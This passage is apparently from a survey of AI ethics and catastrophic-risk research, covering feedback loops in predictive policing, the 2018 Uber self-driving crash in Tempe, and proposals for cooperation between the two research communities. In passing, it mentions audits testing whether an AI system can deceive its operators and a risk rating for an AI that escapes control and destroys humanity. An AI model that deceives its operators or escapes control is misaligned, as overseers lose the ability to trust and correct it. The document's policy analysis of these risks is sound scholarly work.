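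When the two districts have equal crime, each should end up with half the patrols. Instead, the long-run share of red balls is random. It follows a beta distribution, in this case a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the average share is 60% and the standard deviation is about five percentage points. The police will therefore most likely end up sending between 50% and 70% of patrols to East, and no amount of further data will correct the original imbalance.

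The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. Suppose a visit to East turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to West 11% of the time. West should get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run it gets all of them. With 40 of the 100 balls, West supplies about 42% of new records (4.4 out of every 10.4), so its share rises a little. Its share keeps rising, even past 52%, because West's share of new records always exceeds its share of old ones.

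The long-run result can take a very long time to appear, though. If one ignores chance, West would draw level with East after about 6,900 records and would need more than a hundred trillion to reach 90%, which is more crimes than any city has. The result matters more for software that relies on recent data, where a small lead has fewer old records to overcome. PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles and other cities were using, trained on a limited period and gave older crimes less weight. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round.

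Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model for 1,000 simulated days, using drug crime data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation of PredPol. The region with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen region had 7. But estimates from public health data put daily drug use in the first region at only about 1.6 times the level in the second. On those estimates, the first region should have received 61% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

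### The correction and its limits

Their correction discards some of the records. If the police spend 90% of their days in one district, they should drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. Suppose the districts have equal crime and the police discover one crime a day. After 100 days, they have 90 records from the first district and 10 from the second. Dropping 90% of the first set and 10% of the second leaves 9 records from each, which matches the equal crime rates. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction, because in the model those reports don't depend on where the police patrolled.

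Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol by filtering its data, without changing its internal workings. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the ordinary version fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right rates. The corrected version also fluctuated, but around the right rates.

The filter would not help the police who always go to East, because they would have to drop all of East's new records and would have none from West. Somebody has to patrol both districts before the filter can help.

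A vendor could install the filter on its own, so to that extent one firm can repair the fault. But the filter works only if officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues said their solutions might fail without this assumption, and acknowledged considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. A vendor can't make residents trust the police enough to call them, or decide which offences officers look for. It also can't correct other people's use of the same records. If a court's risk tool or an employer's background check draws on arrests from East, people there will still look more dangerous than people in West.

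The model is also built to give each district the same share of the police as it has of the crime. Someone who regards heavy policing as a harm could object to that goal even if the software met it perfectly. The framing trap and Kalluri's question about power both apply here, and better statistics can't resolve either.

On the structural account, bias in software is usually more than an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark that a single company could deal with it applies to the filter but not to the other cases. Ting-An Lin and Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen reached the same conclusion about medicine in a paper that Fehr (2022) describes in *Feminism, Social Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They treated bias in medical AI as a structural injustice that computation alone cannot fix, and used Young's model to divide responsibility among the people who take part.

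### What engineers can do with the critique

Many engineers find this frustrating. They object that critics of whole systems make recommendations that are hard to formalise and build into software, and that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" doesn't tell anyone what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this complaint the "Scoping Argument". Kasirzadeh's paper lends it some support. The practical consequences she drew include relating metrics to social power and finding a trade-off between structural justice and other demands, but she left it to future research to make structural injustice precise enough for that, so an engineer who agrees with her could still have no test to run.

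*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) takes up Kasirzadeh's point but uses "structural injustice" only for what someone can evaluate from a decision system's own data, and sets aside questions of fair procedure. This precision lets an engineer measure structural injustice, but it can also leave out the cause of a person's trouble. The data behind Mandy's loan may not show why her rent went up, so the bank could pass the test without anyone looking into the increase.

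Still, the complaint is too sweeping, because this research has led to modest tools that teams can use. The filter for patrol records consists of one extra random draw, and it came from people who had modelled the surrounding institution. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the five traps into questions for software teams, such as which changes in behaviour they intend and which they might cause by accident.

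The other reply is that some systems should not be built. This follows from the solutionism trap and is clear advice for engineers. It also challenges the complaint's assumption that useful advice must always lead to a better model. If a tool would mainly give the police more power over people they already watch too closely, a more accurate version could make matters worse.

Refusing to build predictive policing software also has limits. The patrol that always went to East needed only a ledger and a rule. A city that rejects the software still has to decide where to send its officers, and if it relies on the same records, it may get the same feedback loop without the filter. A refusal by one vendor may achieve even less, since the city can buy from another. To keep such tools out of use and avoid the loop, residents or officials would have to win a rule that bars the police from using them,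 whoever the vendor is, and then change how the police decide where to patrol.

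## One fatal crash, two structural explanations, 2018–2023

Wartime railways and a borrower in an expensive city differ so much that it is hard to tell whether the two traditions disagree about causes or just study different harms. A fatal crash in Arizona makes the comparison easier because writers from both traditions tried to explain it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

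### What happened in Tempe

The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents without assigning fault.

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system first classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", its label for an unknown object. It then classified her as a bicycle for a while, but never as a pedestrian.

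Each time the label changed, the system stopped using its record of her past positions, so it usually treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic. She was walking across the road, towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

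The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking in case the hazard was a false alarm or the safety driver took over. The driver got no alert when the pause began. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

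The pause was probably not the most important fault. Uber limited the increase in deceleration to 5 metres per second squared each second, so braking through the whole 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph.

Volvo's factory-installed emergency brakes might have saved Herzberg, but Uber disabled them whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in her movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands. Uber's engineers had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash.

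That left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### Causes and charges

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by poorly assessing risks, poorly supervising its drivers and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager working solely on the risks of road testing. About five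 months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though they had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phone use through occasional checks in less than a year.

Two further factors were outside the company. Herzberg had crossed where there was no crosswalk, and drugs may have impaired her judgment. Arizona's transport department had supervised testing too little. The state had no process for approving tests in advance, and the federal road safety regulator only invited companies to submit safety self-assessments.

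In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable, as CityLab (2019) reported, but left open the possibility of charges against the driver. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez, the only person charged, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Pressure on the engineers

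Writing nine months before the NTSB finished its report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to show that an apparent accident can have structural causes. On their account, the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had purposely turned that feature off because they feared an oversensitive system would make their car look worse than competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that reducing the risk also required changing these pressures through regulation and legal liability that applied to every company.

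The NTSB recorded more technical reasons for the same decisions, including false alarms and interference between radars. The two explanations are compatible, because a car that brakes for obstacles that aren't there is an engineering problem and also makes a poor impression in a demonstration. According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the investigators' early findings, Uber had wanted to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior", which fits either motive. Sensor data can't show which motive mattered more. That would require knowing what the engineers and their managers said to each other.

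The decision to remove the second crew member is better evidence of commercial pressure. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. The threat to the unit was also real, although it took longer to materialize than the engineers may have feared. Uber sold the division to a start-up, Aurora, in December 2020, after spending over $1 billion on self-driving cars, according to the New Statesman (2021).

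The crash fits the one-agent test less neatly, because a change in one agent's behaviour could have prevented it. An attentive driver could have saved Herzberg, and Uber probably could have too by leaving Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. The test fits Uber's testing programme as a whole better than it fits this crash. If Uber had replaced Vasquez with another lone driver who had the same dull task and the same lack of supervision, a similar crash might have been nearly as likely.

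The company is harder to excuse in this way. After the crash, Uber turned Volvo's automatic emergency braking back on, put a second person back in each car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. It didn't need its rivals' agreement to make these changes, so it could have made its own tests much safer before the crash, just as a lender can help its own applicants by correcting a biased model.

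### The person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) focuses less on why the car failed than on who was blamed afterwards. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had only limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term predates the crash, since Elish first posted a version of the paper in April 2016.

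One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. The two younger pilots had mostly flown highly automated aircraft, in which they spent more time monitoring than flying. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the crew did not regain control. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish pointed out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

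Elish insisted that a moral crumple zone is more than scapegoating. A scapegoat usually has an accuser who wants to escape blame, whereas a moral crumple zone can form by accident from job descriptions, certification rules and early news coverage. Not every automated system has one. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expected operators to take the blame mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

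The Tempe crash followed that pattern. Police released video of Vasquez looking down, television stations repeated it, and the police chief said that Uber was likely not at fault. Elish questioned whether anyone should have given Vasquez such a job, because decades of research show that people are bad at sitting idle and then taking over in an emergency.

Still, Vasquez is a weaker example than the pilots. They were trying to save the aircraft while working from confusing information, whereas she was watching a show, which company rules and state law forbade. She also told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted her. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but her phone had been streaming since before the car reached a public road, so boredom on the road can't explain all of it. Elish's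 concept helps explain why a case with so many contributing causes ended with one defendant, though it doesn't clear Vasquez.

### Who chose the experiment

Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, wrote in *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020) that Herzberg "did not know that she was part of an experiment". The book's first chapter is called "Who Killed Elaine Herzberg?". Stilgoe accepted that she should not have been in the road and that Vasquez should have been watching it. Crash investigators call these proximate causes. But he thought her death also resulted from more distant choices about how to develop the technology.

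Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated the race between manufacturers as a pressure that pushed Uber into taking risks. Stilgoe wrote instead that Uber chose to test its system quickly and cheaply while "claiming" to be in a race. His wording presents the race as partly a justification that a company offers for what it wanted to do anyway.

Google's experience gives this some support. Google was also developing self-driving cars, but according to Elish it had already decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a person in difficult moments, and had changed its programme accordingly. Competition may explain why Uber was tempted to hurry, but not why the two companies made such different choices.

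Stilgoe also drew attention to who was exposed to the risk. Vasquez had taken a job and Uber had accepted a business risk, but nobody had asked Herzberg whether she wanted to take part in a test. The NTSB reported that a brick path on the central reservation at the crash site looked like a walkway, although signs nearby told pedestrians not to cross. After the crash, the city put up more signs and replaced the path with rocks that were difficult to walk on. These changes may have been sensible, but they meant that pedestrians had to adapt as well as the company. Herzberg had no home address, according to the local fire department. One death can't show that poorer people bear more of the risk of such tests, but an STS researcher would want to find out whether they do.

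In an earlier paper, Stilgoe had called "self-driving" a misleading name, because people's assumptions about social needs and economic opportunities shape these cars as they shape other technologies. If so, other people could have a say in those assumptions. He proposed a "collaborative state", in which governments and the public direct innovation instead of leaving it to companies. *Let us take over!* (2020), a University of Vienna review, describes this as a tentative programme.

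### Five questions about one death

The table sets the three readings side by side.

| Question | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Elish | Stilgoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the structure? | Career and market pressure on engineers | A division of work that gives an operator more responsibility than control | Arrangements that let a company decide how to test a technology in public |
| Who is harmed? | Anyone an unsafe system might hit | The victim, and the worker who takes the blame | A member of the public who never agreed to a test |
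| Who is responsible? | Engineers for the choice, lawmakers and regulators for changing the pressure | Designers, managers and regulators as well as the operator | The company, as well as the people on the road |
| What evidence counts? | Reports of motives inside the firm | News coverage, accident reports, certification rules and research on attention | The crash record and the company's earlier choices |
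| What is the remedy? | Regulation and liability for every firm | Certification that covers how people and machines work together | Public direction of innovation |

The crash only partly supports the view that catastrophic-risk researchers explain harm without culprits, while STS scholars ask who benefits and who must answer for it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said that engineers turned the brakes off on purpose, and they wanted courts to impose liability, so their account assigns more blame than the word "structural" suggested to Shah. But they did not ask who should answer for Herzberg's death or what Uber gained by testing with fewer people. They treated her death as an example of a risk that better incentives would reduce.

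The STS writers also looked beyond individual culprits. Elish's crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, so the driver's treatment, too, may be a harm that nobody intended. Stilgoe praised the NTSB for focusing more on learning from mistakes than on blame. Both were closer to Young's idea that people share responsibility according to their power and position than to a search for one guilty party. The clearer difference is that Elish and Stilgoe also wanted to explain how blame, danger and control were distributed, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly asked what would make another crash less likely.

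These questions complement each other, as legal liability illustrates. Liability deters a company only if the company expects to pay. In Tempe, the criminal penalty fell on an employee whom Uber had left alone in the car and hardly supervised. If companies expect that to happen again, criminal law gives them little reason to hire a second driver. Civil claims can still cost them money, although US law bars plaintiffs from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Changing incentives in the way Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed therefore requires knowing who tends to be blamed, which Elish studied.

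The readings mostly agree on regulation. The NTSB recommended that the federal regulator require safety assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona have a group of experts review each application before allowing a test. National rules would address Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry about competition, because a company could not gain by moving its tests to a more permissive state. An expert review could also follow Elish's advice by examining the driver's task along with the software. Stilgoe would not find expert review sufficient, since the experts can approve a test without consulting anyone who lives in Tempe.

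## Proposals for cooperation, 2018–2023

Between 2018 and 2023, several writers proposed that AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers cooperate despite their different concerns, much as different readings of the Tempe crash all support regulation. Most of these writers described the dispute as one about time, with one group working on "near-term" problems such as biased software and the other on "long-term" problems such as superintelligence.

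### Presentists and futurists

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, suggested in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2016) that the two sides might have more common ground than they thought. He gave the full argument in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He called the sides "presentists", who want to focus on existing AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on AI that might one day transform the world.

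Baum thought the two sides disagreed because they started from different concerns and principles. Many presentists are engineers who distrust speculation and worry that talk of human-level machines will damage their field's respectability. Others, such as the AI scholar Kate Crawford, argued that fear of superintelligence distracts people from discrimination that is already happening. Many futurists believe that all lives, including future ones, count equally. Baum found it ironic that this principle, which makes racial bias in sentencing wrong, can also lead futurists to ignore such bias because they think it may have little effect on the distant future.

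As a remedy, he proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its own sake. He rewrote a paragraph of Crawford's so that it criticised people who celebrate AI as a triumph of science instead of people who warn about extinction. Societalists of both kinds could then persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. They could also support technical research that applies to present and future systems, such as Amodei and colleagues' work on accidents, and help bring people who understand AI into government.

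Almost anyone can claim to benefit society. Kalluri made this complaint about the words "good" and "fair", and it applies here too. The company whose software approved Mandy's loan could call itself societalist without doing anything about her rent.

Baum's tactical advice could also put off the people he wanted to win over. He recommended stressing near-term issues because AI researchers are easier to persuade of their importance, and he expected some of those who took them up to become interested in the long term later. He called this a "win-win". A fairness scholar might suspect that futurists valued her subject mainly as a way to recruit people to long-term work.

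In January 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a shorter appeal, only two pages long, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They called the split into two camps a mistake and argued that the connections between near- and long-term concerns deserved more attention. Their definitions show how hard it is to separate the two. They described near-term issues as "immediate challenges involving fairly clear players and parameters" and long-term ones as "less certain". That contrast is partly about time and partly about how well people understand a problem, and a problem can be both immediate and poorly understood.

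### Four dimensions instead of one

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made this ambiguity their subject. They presented the paper at AIES, and argued that people who say "near-term" or "long-term" may mean any of four things:

- Capabilities: whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
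- Certainty: whether to study problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each of these is a matter of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the first two were different meanings of "near" and "long", and the last two were closer to reasons for choosing a subject.

Confusing them has led people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which most experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and took this as evidence against Bostrom's warnings. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

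They also asked whether injustices that current systems reinforce could have lasting, even irreversible, effects on inequality. The police patrols described earlier show how the four dimensions apply to that question. The capabilities involved are very modest, but the impacts may last for decades. Someone with an arrest record at 20 may fail an employer's background check at 40, and their children may grow up poorer as a result.

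Certainty is mixed because researchers can measure how patrols skew the records but can't easily predict how much of the effect will survive two generations of legal and economic change. The harm could affect millions of people without threatening humanity's survival. It would rank higher on extremity if the inequality became permanent or weakened governments as Dafoe feared.

Under the old division, both camps can easily neglect this question. Presentists would study the bias only as it is now, and futurists would ignore such primitive software. Baum's account shows the second problem, because he described present racial bias as something that might matter little in the long run. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted someone to find out whether it does. They said most of their own research was on the medium- and long-term effects of AI that exists now or may exist fairly soon, because others had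 neglected these effects.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's recommendations were modest. Researchers should say which meaning of "near-term" or "long-term" they intend, state their assumptions and try to understand why other people have different priorities. This would clear up many misunderstandings, but the four dimensions leave out who suffers a harm and who profits from it. Two researchers could give lasting inequality the same position on every dimension and still disagree about what to do. One might want to compensate people in the over-policed district, while the other might care about inequality only as an existential risk factor. Prunkl and Whittlestone did recognise that some people think society should help the worst off first and would probably work on social justice wherever it fell on the other dimensions, but describing that view more clearly does not persuade others to share it.

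### Agreeing without agreeing why

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) looked for a way to cooperate without resolving such disagreements. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had developed in constitutional law. Two judges may both rule that a police search was illegal, one because it invaded privacy and the other because she wants strict limits on state power. They can decide the case without settling which theory is right.

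Stix and Maas thought that AI policy was too urgent to wait until researchers had settled their deeper differences. They proposed that the two communities cooperate on selected projects that would benefit both, while each kept its own perspective. They had in mind policies such as audits of algorithms and limits on military AI. A fairness scholar concerned that software discriminates and a safety researcher concerned that a model could help someone build a weapon can both support a law that gives independent auditors access.

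They also drew on three older fields. Nanotechnology, which Baum had also used, is the closest parallel to AI. Most nanotechnology researchers wanted attention and money to go to existing work rather than research on machines that might later transform the world. Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is a more encouraging precedent. Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. In missile defence, American scientists argued that defences would only push each side to build more missiles, and they contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

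These cases somewhat support the idea that experts have more influence when they ask for the same thing, but they are less helpful for deciding what to ask for. The biologists at Asilomar were also in an unusually strong position, because many of them ran the laboratories whose work they were restricting. Few fairness scholars or safety researchers can stop an AI company's experiments by agreeing among themselves.

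Another difficulty is that the two communities' different reasons for supporting a policy may matter again when they work out its details. Suppose both communities win a law that requires an audit, and the auditor has 100 hours for each system. Fairness scholars may want to spend most of those hours comparing errors across groups of people, while safety researchers may prefer to test whether the system can deceive its operators. Agreeing to have an audit doesn't settle how to divide the hours. The law's division may be hard to change later, so one side could end up having helped entrench a rule under which auditors overlook the harm it cares about most.

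Such agreements are still worth making, since 50 hours of testing for each side's concerns is better than none. But this limitation means they work best for measures that need little interpretation. A coalition formed in 2026 brought people together on a similar basis.

### A joint agenda with 59 authors

One large group had already cooperated in roughly this way. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed ways for AI companies to make claims about their systems that outsiders could check. They wanted to go beyond ethical principles, which dozens of organisations had published but nobody could enforce.

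The report had 59 authors with 30 affiliations between them, including OpenAI, Google, Intel, the Future of Humanity Institute and several universities. Four of the five lead authors came from OpenAI or the two Cambridge centres where Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked. The full list included Ó hÉigeartaigh, Prunkl, Stix, Dafoe and David Krueger, who later criticised the split between accidents and misuse. According to the report, everyone other than the lead authors was listed for contributing ideas or work, which did not imply full endorsement.

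Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations about institutions, software and hardware. The four about institutions were:

- Third-party auditing. An independent auditor would get access to a company's confidential information and check its claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. A task force would first work out how to conduct such audits and who should pay for them.
- Red team exercises. People would take on the role of attackers and look for weaknesses in a system or an organisation, and companies would share the methods that worked.
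- Bias and safety bounties. Companies would pay outsiders who found problems, as many software firms already pay people who report security flaws.
- Incident sharing. Companies would publish cases in which their systems caused harm or could have done so, perhaps anonymously, through a common database.

The bounties are the clearest example of how one measure could serve both communities. Brundage and colleagues mentioned researchers who had found racial bias in a medical algorithm that affected millions of patients. A bounty could reward a discovery like that, and the same scheme could reward someone who showed that a supposedly safe robot takes dangerous risks while exploring. Brundage and colleagues cautioned that bias and unsafe exploration have different causes and need different remedies, so a company might have to run the two kinds of bounty differently.

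The report also applied structural reasoning to companies. A company that publishes its incidents bears all the embarrassment, while its competitors learn from them too. If only one company publishes, it may look more dangerous than the others. A neutral organisation that collected incidents and removed the companies' names would reduce this disadvantage. Outside checks could also help in the earlier example of five firms in a race, because a firm has less reason to rush if it can see that its rivals are testing properly. Brundage and colleagues stressed that companies' claims would not be enough without governments and laws.

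The report's agenda was narrower than many AI ethics researchers would have liked. It acknowledged that a developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values, how far it consults affected communities and what recourse it gives people, but it mostly concentrated on verifiable claims, so the software behind Mandy's loan could pass an audit. The AI Now Institute, a prominent centre for research on AI's present effects on society, was not among the 30 affiliations. The report did use fairness research, including earlier work on internal audits and on documenting the biases of models and datasets.

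### Two proposals from 2023

By 2023, relations between the communities had broken down, and a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI had provoked angry replies. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, complained that people in AI ethics and regulation were struggling to "think two thoughts at the same time". They pointed out that companies and governments routinely prepare for likely small harms and unlikely disasters together. The managers of a chemical firm can try to prevent spills while also planning for a future in which their business may no longer be viable.

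Sætra and Danaher recommended the standard tools of risk management, including the risk matrix, which plots each risk by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rated an AI that escapes control and destroys humanity as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination by software as very high in likelihood and lower in impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to somebody else or end the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher hoped that critics of extinction warnings could use the language of risk management to argue that others were giving extinction too much weight.

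The matrix is less helpful when people cannot agree even roughly on a likelihood. With a world population of 8 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance corresponds to 80 million. Those figures would justify very different policies, and we cannot determine from any record of past extinctions which probability is closer to the truth. Counting future generations would widen the gap.

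Sætra and Danaher acknowledged that some people regard choosing which risks to put in a matrix as a political act, because the choice gives attention to one set of worries and to the people who hold them. They wanted to separate the evaluation of a risk from the politics of discussing it, but they doubted that the strongest critics would agree on a matrix. They thought a limited truce over a few regulations was possible, though perhaps unlikely, and cited Stix and Maas as having suggested one.

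A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many catastrophic-risk researchers read, had taken a different approach earlier that year, soon after the release of GPT-4. The writer argued that the two communities had the same opponent, a few AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, that could make decisions affecting everyone with hardly any oversight. Some critics thought language models were "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them, while other people thought superintelligence was near. The writer argued that in either case the same companies were imposing the danger on everyone else. If the models were stupid, people would suffer because companies had oversold them, and if the models became superintelligent, people might all die.

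The proposed remedy was a broad political coalition that would try to slow or stop research on the most advanced AI and dampen the hype, using newspaper articles, protests, lawsuits and competition law. The writer came from research on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Small coalitions had reportedly held back that technology for at least a decade. In the AI coalition, safety researchers could make the issue feel urgent, and ethics researchers would add their stronger record of resisting hype.

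The post's conclusion that a common opponent leads to common demands was too hasty. Suppose governments required a licence for the largest models and only three companies could afford to meet the conditions. Someone worried mainly about extinction might welcome this, because three companies are easier to watch than thirty, while someone worried mainly about concentrated power might think the law had made the problem worse. Not all of the harms come from AI companies, either; for example, the police patrol would still return to the same district if OpenAI closed.

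Another objection, raised in discussion of the post, was that coalition members may stop saying what they believe for fear of seeming strange to their allies. The reply was that allies also bring knowledge that no single group has, so a coalition could improve or worsen its members' thinking.

### Peace over time, or a common cause?

Of these proposals, only the forum post rested mainly on a common source of harm. The others mostly tried to settle the argument about time. Baum did give societalists a common opponent in researchers who don't care about AI's effects, but he was concerned more with those researchers' motives than with anyone's power. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that time was a poor way to describe the disagreement. Brundage and colleagues identified causes that mattered to both sides, including secrecy and the temptation to cut corners in a race, but they aimed to make claims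 checkable, not to reconcile two communities.

The structural perspective was available as a common explanation from 2019, but neither Prunkl and Whittlestone nor Sætra and Danaher built on it. The forum post came closer, because it attributed different harms to the same distribution of power. Its writer was also far more willing to name culprits than most writers on structural risk, insisting that AI development was a choice by a small number of people and objecting to blaming humanity as a whole. This position resembles Stilgoe's account of Uber more than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy, in which the slope matters more than the trigger.

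### Who made the offers

Most of the early proposals came from people at institutes concerned with existential risk or the long-term future. Baum and Ó hÉigeartaigh clearly belong to this group, as does Prunkl, who was at the Future of Humanity Institute. Cave and Whittlestone worked at the Leverhulme Centre, which studied a much wider range of problems but had close ties to the existential-risk centre. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* came from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative. Later proposals came less often from such institutes. Stix was at Eindhoven University of Technology, Sætra taught at a Norwegian university college, and Danaher was a legal scholar in Galway.

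These people do not represent a single side. Prunkl and Whittlestone, for example, studied present systems more than superintelligence. Still, who makes an offer affects how others receive it. In a post that the Future of Life Institute (2018) republished, the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna called people who care about the safety of current and future systems "natural allies". Five years later, the linguist Emily Bender, a leading critic of AI hype, said that people focused on existential risk were "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. Sætra and Danaher reported that she saw them as powerful latecomers who overlooked critics' years of work. An offer to bridge two literatures does little to answer her complaint, which was about the other group's influence and conduct.

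Others on the ethics side were more receptive. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised both Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper and Stix and Maas's. It agreed that the divide was artificial, and added that the divide kept each group from noticing relevant work by the other. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated decisions on people, took a position between Krakovna's and Bender's in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It said that it took long-term risks seriously, but objected to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives while highly capable existing models already need urgent regulation.

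## Mutual suspicion, 2020–2026

An earlier dispute at Google helps explain Bender's complaint about influence and conduct. In 2020 she co-wrote a paper on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and two of her co-authors lost their jobs at Google in the dispute that followed. Although the dispute had nothing to do with human extinction, it gave AI ethics researchers good reason to ask who pays for AI research and what the payer wants in return, and they soon asked this about AI safety.

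### The dispute at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team studying AI ethics. In late November 2020 an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her own name and those of several colleagues from it. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the paper had already passed Google's internal review. Gebru's manager read her a list of its supposed faults but had instructions not to send her a copy. By her account, one criticism was that the paper was too bleak about the technology, which Google was already using in its search engine.

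Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made the review process more open in future. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team could manage without her. She also emailed a list for women at Google's AI lab and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia replied that Gebru's employment should end sooner. According to Time, Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. In February 2021 the company fired Mitchell too and accused her of taking confidential documents. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she had been retrieving her notes on alleged discrimination.

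According to Time, "Stochastic Parrots", as the paper is usually called, argued that the biases in language models were no accident, because companies had chosen speed over safety. Gebru later wrote that she and her co-authors had warned of a "race to the bottom". Their case was therefore partly structural from the start, since they blamed competition for the neglect of known problems.

Google's position in fairness research made the episode more alarming. Simonite reported that large companies such as Google had sponsored the field's conferences, awarded grants and hired its most prominent experts. Independent experts in chemicals or mining are wary of company-funded researchers who study pollution, but company-funded researchers were at the centre of fairness research in AI.

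### Gebru's case against effective altruism

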